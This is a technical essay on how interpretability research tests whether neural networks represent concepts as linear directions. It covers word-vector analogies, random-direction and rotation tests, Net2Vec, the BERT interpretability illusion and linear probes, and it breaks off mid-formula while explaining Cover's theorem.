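# Concepts as linear directions in neural networks: the origins of the assumption and how it has been tested

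## Hidden representations, directions and what "linear" can mean

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of it assumes that a network represents a human concept, such as "striped", as a direction in a space whose coordinates are the network's internal values. This assumption is usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Researchers rely on it to look for concepts inside image classifiers and language models, estimate how much a concept matters to an output, and push a network towards or away from some behaviour. But "linear" covers several different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

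### Activation space

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Its output for a given input is its *activation*. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A hidden layer with $n$ units turns an input $x$ into a list of $n$ activations, $h(x)$, which is a point in an $n$-dimensional *activation space*. Each unit supplies one axis of this space. Together the axes form the *natural basis*, and the vector $e_i$, with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, points along the axis of unit $i$.

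Real layers often have hundreds or thousands of units, but this example uses two. Suppose that a picture of a plain cup gives the activations $(1, 2)$, and that the same picture with stripes on the cup gives $(4, 6)$. These inputs form a *counterfactual pair* because they differ in one concept and nothing else. Subtracting the first point from the second gives $(3, 4)$, which has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Dividing by this length gives $v=(0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length one, or *direction*. Both units respond to the stripes, so $v$ lies along neither axis and neither unit can be called the stripe unit.

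The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results: $u\cdot v=u_1v_1+u_2v_2$. When $v$ has length one, $h\cdot v$ is the *projection* of $h$ onto $v$, that is, how far along $v$ the point lies. The plain cup lies at $0.6\cdot 1+0.8\cdot 2=2.2$ and the striped cup at $0.6\cdot 4+0.8\cdot 6=7.2$. Projecting onto $e_1$ simply returns the activation of the first unit, so looking at a single unit is a special case of looking along a direction. To compare two vectors regardless of their lengths, researchers use *cosine similarity*,

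$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

A *hyperplane* is a flat boundary that divides the space in two. It contains every point $h$ for which $w\cdot h+b=0$. The *normal vector* $w$ is at right angles to the boundary, and the number $b$ sets the boundary's position. In two dimensions, a hyperplane is a line. With $w=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $b=-5$, $w\cdot h+b$ is −2.8 for the plain cup and +2.2 for the striped cup, so the line runs between them.

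### Four claims

Now take many counterfactual pairs $(x, x')$, where $x'$ has the concept and $x$ lacks it. The weakest thing one might mean by a linear representation is *linear separability*: some hyperplane has all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other,

$$w\cdot h(x')+b>0 \quad\text{and}\quad w\cdot h(x)+b<0 \quad\text{for every pair.}$$

This is the claim that a linear probe tests, a probe being a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations.

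A different claim is that the concept has *one consistent direction*. Adding the concept then always moves the activations the same way, though not always equally far:

$$h(x')-h(x)=\alpha v,\qquad \alpha>0,$$

with the same $v$ for every pair and an $\alpha$ that may vary. *Additivity* also fixes the distance, so that $h(x')-h(x)=v$ for every pair. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, set out these three notions side by side for image models. In their version of the second, $\alpha$ may be any real number. That is rather permissive, since with a negative $\alpha$ stripes could push cups one way and shirts the opposite way along the same line. Hence the requirement of a positive multiple above.

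A second pair, a plain and a striped shirt, shows how the three can differ. The cup pair stays at $(1,2)\to(4,6)$, and the table gives four possible positions for the shirts.

| Plain shirt → striped shirt | Difference | Separable? | One direction? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)\to(9,0)$ | $(6,0)$ | yes | no | no |
| $(3,0)\to(9,8)$ | $(6,8)$ | yes | yes | no |
| $(3,0)\to(6,4)$ | $(3,4)$ | yes | yes | yes |
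| $(7,10)\to(10,14)$ | $(3,4)$ | no | yes | yes |

In the first row, the old line still separates plain from striped, but the two differences have a cosine similarity of only 0.6. Separability guarantees that each difference has a positive dot product with $w$. This constraint is very loose in a space with many dimensions, so two such differences can be nearly perpendicular or even have a negative cosine similarity.

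In the bottom row, both pairs differ by exactly the same vector, but no line can separate the plain items from the striped ones. The change from cup to shirt runs in the same direction as the change from plain to striped, so the four points lie on a single straight line, in the order plain, striped, plain, striped. Additivity therefore implies a consistent direction, but neither implies separability.

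The first three claims concern only where the points lie. The fourth, *causal use*, concerns what the rest of the network does with them. Let $g$ be everything between this layer and the output. The network uses the direction $v$ if $g(h(x)+\alpha v)$ differs from $g(h(x))$ in the way we would expect from a change in the concept. In the third row of the table, additivity is exact. Suppose the next layer is a single unit with weights $(4,-3)$. Its input is $-2$ for either cup and $12$ for either shirt, so it separates cups from shirts but does not respond to stripes, because $(4,-3)\cdot(3,4)=0$. A probe on the earlier layer would find the stripes, even though the network makes no use of them. Exact additivity does mean that adding $v$ to $h(x)$ gives $h(x')$, so the output changes exactly as much as it does when stripes appear in the picture, which may be not at all.

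Conversely, a direction can affect the output without being the one along which the concept changes. Adding almost any vector that has a non-zero dot product with the next layer's weights will change the output. In this example, a step along $(1,0)$ changes the sum but does not turn any plain object into a striped one.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the normal vector $w$ of a separating hyperplane and the difference vector $h(x')-h(x)$ are different kinds of object. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of $n$ numbers, and in the cup example they even point the same way. Suppose we double the activations of the first unit and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it. The network still computes the same function, but the difference vector for the cups becomes $(6,4)$, and the normal vector that gives the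 same classifications becomes $(0.3, 0.8)$. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.81. In general, if an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates to $h'=Ah$, a difference vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and a normal vector $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Treating the two as interchangeable therefore requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles in the space.

Cosine similarities between difference vectors also depend on that assumption. In the first row of the table, the same rescaling raises the cosine from 0.6 to 0.83. Separability, a consistent direction and additivity all still hold after the rescaling. In real networks, the last two hold at best approximately, so researchers have to measure how closely they hold, usually with cosines.

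### Word vectors

The best-known early evidence for meaningful directions came from language. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a model learns for each word in its vocabulary. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took such vectors from a recurrent neural network, one that reads text word by word, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same offset: "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". This gave them a way to answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". They computed

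$$y=x_b-x_a+x_c$$

and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to $y$. King minus man plus woman gives a vector very close to that of queen. On 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", their best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time. Guessing succeeds in a small fraction of a percent of cases, and latent semantic analysis, an older technique without a neural network, managed 16.5% at best. Nobody had trained the network to do analogies.

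A second paper from the same year, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), introduced faster ways of learning the vectors and a larger test, now known as the Google analogy test, with 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical questions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) cite this paper in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, to which people usually trace the idea of concept directions in image networks. Szegedy and colleagues inspected the images that most strongly activate random directions and concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual unit, carries the meaning. They call the conclusion that Mikolov and colleagues reached about words "similar, but even stronger". They add that word vectors are stable only up to a rotation of the space, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean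 anything.

Of the four claims, analogies mainly test additivity, since the method assumes one constant offset per relation. The offset doesn't have to be exactly constant to pass the test, because the computed point only has to be nearer to the right word than to any other word in the vocabulary, and the search skips the three words in the question, which are often close by. A variant by Levy and Goldberg compares the direction of $x_d-x_c$ with that of $x_b-x_a$, where $d$ is the candidate answer. It ignores their lengths, so it tests for a consistent direction rather than a constant offset, and they reported that it does better on some relations. Neither version tests causal use.

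The effect looks less general when more relations are tested. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reported 75% accuracy on the Google test with 300-dimensional vectors trained on 42 billion tokens. But that test covers few relations and weights them unevenly. Two of its categories pair capitals with countries, and together they make up 56.72% of the semantic questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader test with 99,200 questions on 40 relations, divided equally among inflection, word formation, dictionary relations such as synonymy, and facts about the world. GloVe vectors averaged 28.5% on it.

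In the 2016 study, Gladkova and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on the new one. The drop is often quoted as being from about 75% to under 30%, but those figures come from two different sets of vectors. The GloVe vectors did best on inflections. They reached 20% on only three of the ten word-formation relations (such as "life" to "lifeless"), and they also did badly on dictionary relations, even though the new test accepts several right answers for some questions. A typical mistake, made by the simpler count-based vectors tested alongside GloVe, was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to what?" with "potatoes".

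A low score may mean that the vectors don't contain the relation, or that they contain it in a form that a constant offset misses. Gladkova and colleagues suspect both but don't settle the question. Either way, the constant-offset pattern illustrated by king and queen holds for some relations and fails for many others, so the result is much weaker than its fame suggests.

### The hypothesis and its name

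The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" is much younger than the idea. For *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase. They found three from before 2022, published in 1976, 2001 and 2007, all on unrelated topics. They found 2 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025, as of that December. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), placed the hypothesis first among the field's core hypotheses.

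Lee and colleagues credit the surge to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who in *Toy Models of Superposition* called a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. A *feature* is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. It may be a human concept, or something for which people have no word. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and when several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2,\dots$ the activations are

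$$x_1W_1+x_2W_2+\dots$$

Only the step from features to activations is linear. According to the paper, the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input. Detecting "striped" from pixels, for example, requires non-linear computation.

This formula implies only some of the four claims. If two inputs differ only in the strength of feature $i$, their activations differ by a multiple of $W_i$, which is a consistent direction. If the feature is either on or off, they differ by the same vector every time, which is additivity. The formula does not imply separability, as the last row of the table shows. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore split the hypothesis into the claim that features are linearly embedded in the activations and the claim that a linear function can read them back out. The formula does not imply causal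 use either.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later found a different ambiguity in its definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the definition had conflated the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, combining by addition and growing stronger by scaling. Olah thought the second idea was much deeper, and was not confident that either definition would last. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), there is still no agreed formulation.

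However it is worded, the hypothesis has a strong and a weak form, both dating from 2024. The *strong* form holds that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction, while the *weak* form holds this only of some features. A single well-established exception is enough to refute the strong form. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because finding one non-linear feature doesn't show that the others are non-linear, so Lee and colleagues doubt whether it should be called a hypothesis.

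## Inspecting the inputs that most excite a direction

To find out what a hidden unit responds to, researchers often run many inputs through the network and look at the few that give the unit its highest activations. By 2013 several groups had done this with image networks and found units whose top images shared a recognisable theme. The practice assumes that a layer's units are better suited to interpretation than other directions in its activation space. The first experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy and colleagues, tests that assumption.

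### Units and random directions

Szegedy and colleagues write $\phi(x)$ for a layer's activations, called $h(x)$ above, and angle brackets for the dot product. For unit $i$, they searched a set $\mathcal{I}$ of images kept out of training for

$$x'=\underset{x\in\mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\,\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle,$$

the image with the highest activation, along with others that came close to it. They then replaced the unit's axis $e_i$ with a random direction $v$ and searched again:

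$$x'=\underset{x\in\mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\,\langle\phi(x),v\rangle.$$

They did this with a small network for handwritten digits, using MNIST test images, and with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, using ImageNet validation images. For the digits, they show four units and four random directions. One unit's top images are all 0s, 5s and 6s, and they describe it in the caption as sensitive to a "lower round stroke". One random direction's top images are almost all 5s. The AlexNet images look just as coherent for random directions as for units.

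Szegedy and colleagues made these judgements by eye. The paper has no score, no independent raters and no rows of randomly chosen images for comparison, and they didn't report how many directions had top images with nothing in common. They saw no difference, so they concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and therefore that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

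That is mainly a negative result about units. The directions were chosen at random and described afterwards, rather than found by starting with a concept such as "striped". The experiment therefore doesn't test separability, a consistent direction, additivity or causal use, although the 2018 paper that introduced concept activation vectors cites it as evidence that combinations of units can carry meaning.

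### Adversarial examples

The paper is much better known for its second finding. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give an image $x$ a wrong label $l$, chosen in advance:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values. They could only solve this approximately, but they found such a change for every image they tried on every network. These altered images are *adversarial examples*. For AlexNet the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. People can hardly see such a change, yet AlexNet labelled every altered picture that the paper prints an ostrich.

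Random noise does far less damage. On the digits, distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while noise of strength 1, which makes the digits hard for people to read, left it at 51%. The distorted examples also fool other networks to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data and tested the second on examples made for the first. Its error rate was 5.9%, against 2.4% for noise of similar strength. When they scaled the distortions up to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise.

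This limits what the first finding can show. A classifier's output depends on the picture only through the hidden layers, so when the label flips, the hidden activations must have changed, even though no visible concept has. A ranking of ordinary photographs will never reveal such changes. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that top images give some insight into how a network treats a particular subset of inputs, but that the method "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain".

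One can instead construct an input that excites the direction as strongly as possible. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step. Without constraints, they get images full of high-frequency patterns, which they think are closely related to adversarial examples. Constraining the image to look natural helps, but the strongest constraints bring back the risk of mistaking a correlation for a cause.

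### A worked example

There is also a problem with the ranking itself. Suppose that a layer has two units and that the test images fall into three clusters: dogs around $(3,0)$, cars around $(0,3)$ and flowers around $(-3,-3)$. Every image lies within 0.25 of its cluster's centre. Now pick an arbitrary direction, say $v=(0.8,0.6)$. The three centres have these projections:

$$0.8\cdot3=2.4,\qquad 0.6\cdot3=1.8,\qquad -0.8\cdot3-0.6\cdot3=-4.2.$$

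The dogs score between 2.15 and 2.65 and the cars between 1.55 and 2.05, so every dog outranks every car. The top ten images are all dogs, so it would be natural to call $v$ the dog direction.

But moving along $v$ does not turn other things into dogs. Moving a car at $(0,3)$ five units along $v$ takes it to $(4,6)$. Its projection rises from 1.8 to 6.8, far above that of any dog, yet its distance from the centre of the dog cluster grows from about 4.2 to 6.1.

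More than nine in ten directions in this plane, not just $v$, give top images from a single cluster. The images are coherent because the network places similar pictures close together, and the top-ranked images come from whichever cluster lies farthest along the chosen direction. Coherent top images are therefore evidence of clusters, but they can't show that $v$ is a concept direction.

### Rotating the axes

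Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They collected images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A unit in a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, produces a map of activations across the picture. For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues kept only the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% over the whole dataset. They compared this mask $M_k$ with the region $L_c$ labelled with concept $c$, using *intersection over union*:

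$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The score is 1 if the mask and label coincide everywhere and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. Changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks in the study.

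They then took the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and applied a random rotation $Q$ to the activations, so that each new axis was a random direction in the old space. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if units were no better than random directions. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further as the rotation increased.

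The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it. If $g$ is again the rest of the network and $r=Q\phi(x)$, then $g(Q^{\top}r)$ is exactly the original output. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the upper layers on rotated activations in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without rotation. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

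The longer study suggests a likely reason why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some concepts, such as "head", the best direction after rotation had top images that looked very consistent, but it overlapped less with the labels over the whole dataset than the best unit did. Top images show only a handful of cases, while the overlap score also falls when the direction misses heads. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and co-authors wrote that both results were compatible with their own experience, in which random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than units did.

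### Single units and fitted combinations

The rotation test compares units with random directions, not with well-chosen ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made the second comparison on the same labelled images. For each concept they learned a weight $w_k$ for every unit in a layer and predicted the concept's region from

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}\big(A_k(x)>T_k\big)\Big).$$

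$A_k(x)$ is the unit's activation at a given position, and $T_k$ is the threshold for the top 0.5% of its activations. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the activation exceeds $T_k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1.

In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in conv5. On the simpler task of deciding whether a picture contains the concept, the share was 85% to 90% in every layer. For some colours, the combination did up to four times better.

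It is unsurprising that combinations did better, since a single unit is a combination with all the other weights at zero. A fitted combination should do worse only when the fitting goes wrong, and Fong and Vedaldi trace most of the cases where it did worse to concepts with few examples or very small objects. The number of units needed is more informative. When they allowed only the most heavily weighted units in conv5, accuracy at deciding whether a concept was present levelled off at around 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. For marking where a concept appeared in an image, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Units also serve several concepts at once. For example, one in conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

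The images that most excite a unit don't show how often it misses a concept. The best single unit for "dog" scores zero on many individual pictures of dogs, often because its activation never reaches the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommend showing examples from every tenth of the score distribution. The regions marked by single units made sense only in the higher-scoring pictures, while those marked by combinations of units were informative in most pictures.

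Fong and Vedaldi also tried word-vector arithmetic on the learned weights. Grass plus blue minus green was closest to sky, though the cosine similarity was only 0.17. The arithmetic doesn't test additivity, because it uses weights for recognising concepts rather than differences between activations.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automated the judgement of top images by scoring each direction on how similar its five top images are to one another. Their measure of visual similarity agreed moderately well with people's judgements for early layers. In an early layer of an image classifier, directions found with K-means, a standard method for finding clusters, scored higher than single units. This is weaker evidence for concept directions than it looks, because K-means finds directions that point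 at clusters, and a direction scores well when its top images come from one cluster. The arbitrary direction in the worked example also produced top images from one cluster.

### One direction, several meanings

If the top images depend on which cluster lies farthest along a direction, they should change when the dataset changes. Without the dogs, $v$ in the worked example becomes a "car direction". In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this effect in BERT, a 2018 language model with 768 units in its final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most excited unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets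 and briefcases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set held the ten that most excited a direction or ten chosen at random. The 2013 experiment had no such control.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a single unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
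| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Top sentences do share patterns, and random directions yield them about as often as units do. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the study gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, it could have missed a true gap of almost 20 percentage points either way. The patterns also changed with the dataset, with each unit having an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

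Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the four collections occupy regions of activation space different enough for a linear classifier to tell them apart. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region. Third, some annotators saw patterns very readily. One recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, and another recorded 23 for 40. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) adds a fourth reason, the habit of looking only at inputs with high activations.

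Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish local, dataset-level and global concepts. A *local* concept is a cluster with no direction attached. For example, sentences about mathematics may lie close together even if no direction leads to more and more mathematics. A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region one dataset occupies. For a *global* concept, moving along the direction makes the concept more common from any starting point. Only global concepts come close to having one consistent direction, and even they require only that the concept become more common along it, not that the shift be the same for every pair of inputs.

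Global directions seem to exist in BERT, but they are rare. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each collection's sentences into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of unit–word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though chance alone would almost never produce a steady trend in all four.

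Researchers still use top-activating examples widely. According to *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), the best examples in a body of text may excite a direction only weakly or be about something else. To address this, the paper trains a language model to write text that excites a given direction. Such text can produce a stronger response, but a stronger response doesn't establish what the direction represents. In the worked example, the point $(4,6)$ scores higher than every dog.

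### Why units can be special and still not be enough

The rotation test's evidence for single units is compatible with *Net2Vec*'s evidence for combinations of units. For example, a concept direction in a layer of 256 units might put a weight of 0.6 on one unit and 0.05 on each of the others. Its length is almost exactly 1, because $0.6^2+255\cdot0.05^2\approx1$, so the main unit's axis has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the concept. For a random direction, the similarity is typically about $1/\sqrt{256}\approx0.06$. The main unit is therefore roughly ten times better aligned with the concept than a random direction is, but it accounts for only 36% of the concept direction's squared length.

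Units are probably favoured over other directions partly because many layers apply a non-linear function to each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a *privileged basis*. For example, a function that replaces negative values with zero turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. But if the point is first rotated by 45 degrees to $(\sqrt2,0)$, the function leaves it unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1,-1)$. The result depends on the choice of axes, which may encourage training to line features up with them. A layer's limited size works against this alignment. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a layer with 256 units can't give every concept its own unit when the network has far more than 256 concepts to tell apart. The network has to reuse units in combinations, and superposition is one proposed form of this.

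None of this yet shows that the network uses its concept-like units. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering the unit changes the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben finds very weak evidence that single units meet this standard.

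In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set small groups of units to zero in a layer of 512. Removing the four that mattered most for "ski resort", which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene barely changed. With only those 20 left in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The network clearly relies on these units to recognise ski resorts, but the experiment doesn't show whether the snow unit is where it represents snow.

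In language models, the answer depends on which part of the model is examined. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block contains a small network whose neurons each apply a non-linear function to their own input. The blocks add their results to a running sum, the *residual stream*, which has no such function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how an eight-billion-parameter Llama model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons inside the blocks reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly when the researchers fixed all the other neurons at their average values. The researchers needed about 100 times as many units when they used the same small networks' outputs to the residual stream instead.

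Even in the residual stream, the axes are not entirely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) repeated the rotation test there on 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model with the most similar axis of another and measured the correlation on fresh sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. They also matched linguistic features, such as correct grammar and the pleasantness of a word, better than random axes did, though not in every model. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than either. In image networks, the original axes come much closer to the best possible match.

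The preference for the original axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, so most of it is learned. Because the residual stream applies no function to individual units, de Varda and colleagues suspect the preference is a side effect of Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately.

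## Reading information out of layers with linear classifiers

A linear probe starts from labels, whereas looking at top inputs starts from a direction that researchers name afterwards. Researchers decide what to look for in a layer, label inputs accordingly, and train the probe to predict the labels. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to image networks. Two other groups independently introduced it for language in the same year, according to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019).

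### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio leave the network's own weights alone. For each input they record the activations $h_k$ of layer $k$ and pass them to a separate classifier,

$$f_k(h_k)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k+b).$$

With $D$ classes, $W$ has $D$ rows of weights and $b$ has $D$ numbers, so $Wh_k+b$ gives one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training changes only $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class. This problem is convex, so a high error isn't the result of training getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

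Researchers can also train probes while the network is still learning. Networks learn from gradients, signals that run backwards from the output and determine how each weight should change. Alain and Bengio block the probes' gradients from reaching the network, because they would otherwise change the layers to make them easier to read. They compare their probes to thermometers, which measure temperature in many places without changing it.

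With two classes, the probe's predictions depend on $W$ only through the difference between its two rows, $w_1-w_2$. The decision boundary is a hyperplane with this difference as its normal vector, which later methods took as the direction of a concept. Alain and Bengio report the probes' error rates but not the directions of their weights.

Some early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million activations, so a probe for 1,000 classes would take up several gigabytes, more than the network itself. To shrink the probe, Alain and Bengio either keep a fixed random subset of the activations or pool each channel (one unit's map of activations across the image) into a single number. Having fewer inputs also makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples.

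### Why later layers can be easier to read

A layer computes its activations from the previous layer and nothing else, so it can't add information about the input. The *data processing inequality* states this formally. If $y$ is the correct label and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, then

$$I(y;h_{k+1})\le I(y;h_k).$$

Probes usually do better on later layers, even though these hold no more information about the input than earlier ones. Alain and Bengio explain this with a picture of a lion, shown once as an image and once as a page of raw file contents. The raw file holds at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the image.

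A small example shows how a layer can lose information and still become easier to read. Take two units that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the label be "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. The "yes" points $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are opposite corners of a square, and so are the "no" points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so no line separates them. Now let the next layer compute

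$$a=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1).$$

Both "yes" points move to $(1,0)$, while the "no" points move to $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$. The sum $a-2b$ is now 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so a linear probe makes no mistakes. The new layer holds 1.5 bits about the input instead of 2, because it no longer distinguishes $(0,1)$ from $(1,0)$, which have the same label.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors and measure how much an input $X$ improves the best prediction of $Y$ that the family can make:

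$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a prediction made without any input. If $\mathcal V$ contains all linear probes, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that a linear probe can reach. In the example, the usable information about the label rises from 0 bits to 1, although the mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. Computation can create usable information, much as decrypting a message makes it readable without adding anything to it. Probe accuracy therefore depends on the type of classifier, and a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

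### What the first probes found

Alain and Bengio first tested probes on a small network for MNIST's handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, the probes' error on test images fell from 8% on the input to 2% on later layers, whose weights were still random. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. After training, the error fell at almost every step through the network.

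In ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a linear probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block, 0.77 after the eighth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only once from block to block, from 0.76 to 0.77. The high error at the input partly reflects pooling, which leaves one number per channel and so gave the first probe only three numbers for a colour picture. Later probes have more inputs because the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 across the blocks. But the error still falls from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the number of channels can't explain all of the improvement.

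Inception v3 showed the same gradual improvement after two weeks of training. Each probe received 1,000 randomly chosen activations from its layer. The comparison between layers is rough, because that sample covers a quarter of the activations in the smallest layers and well under 1% of those in the largest.

Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the last layer of a classifier is linear and training therefore pushes the layer before it towards linear separability. The training objective doesn't require linear separability in the middle layers, and Alain and Bengio were surprised at how regularly it improved there.

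They also used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a 128-layer network for MNIST, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned, and its falling training loss did not indicate a problem, but probes showed that the bypassed layers carried no useful signal.

In all these experiments, the labels were the classes that the network itself had to predict. A short passage on "other objectives" mentions that one could use different labels to check whether a layer contains some other factor, but the paper doesn't test any concept, such as "striped", inside a network trained for something else. Of the four claims, the experiments address only separability, and they show only how close the network comes to it, since even the best ResNet-50 probe misclassified almost a third of the pictures.

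### Any labels will do if there are enough dimensions

Probing for a new concept often involves far fewer examples than ImageNet offers, and then a perfect score on the training examples may mean nothing. A result usually known as *Cover's theorem* gives the exact number of ways in which a hyperplane can divide a set of points. Take $p$ points in $n$ dimensions in general position, meaning that no $n+1$ of them lie on a single hyperplane. There are $2^p$ ways to label them "yes" or "no", and of these

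$$C(p,n)=2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

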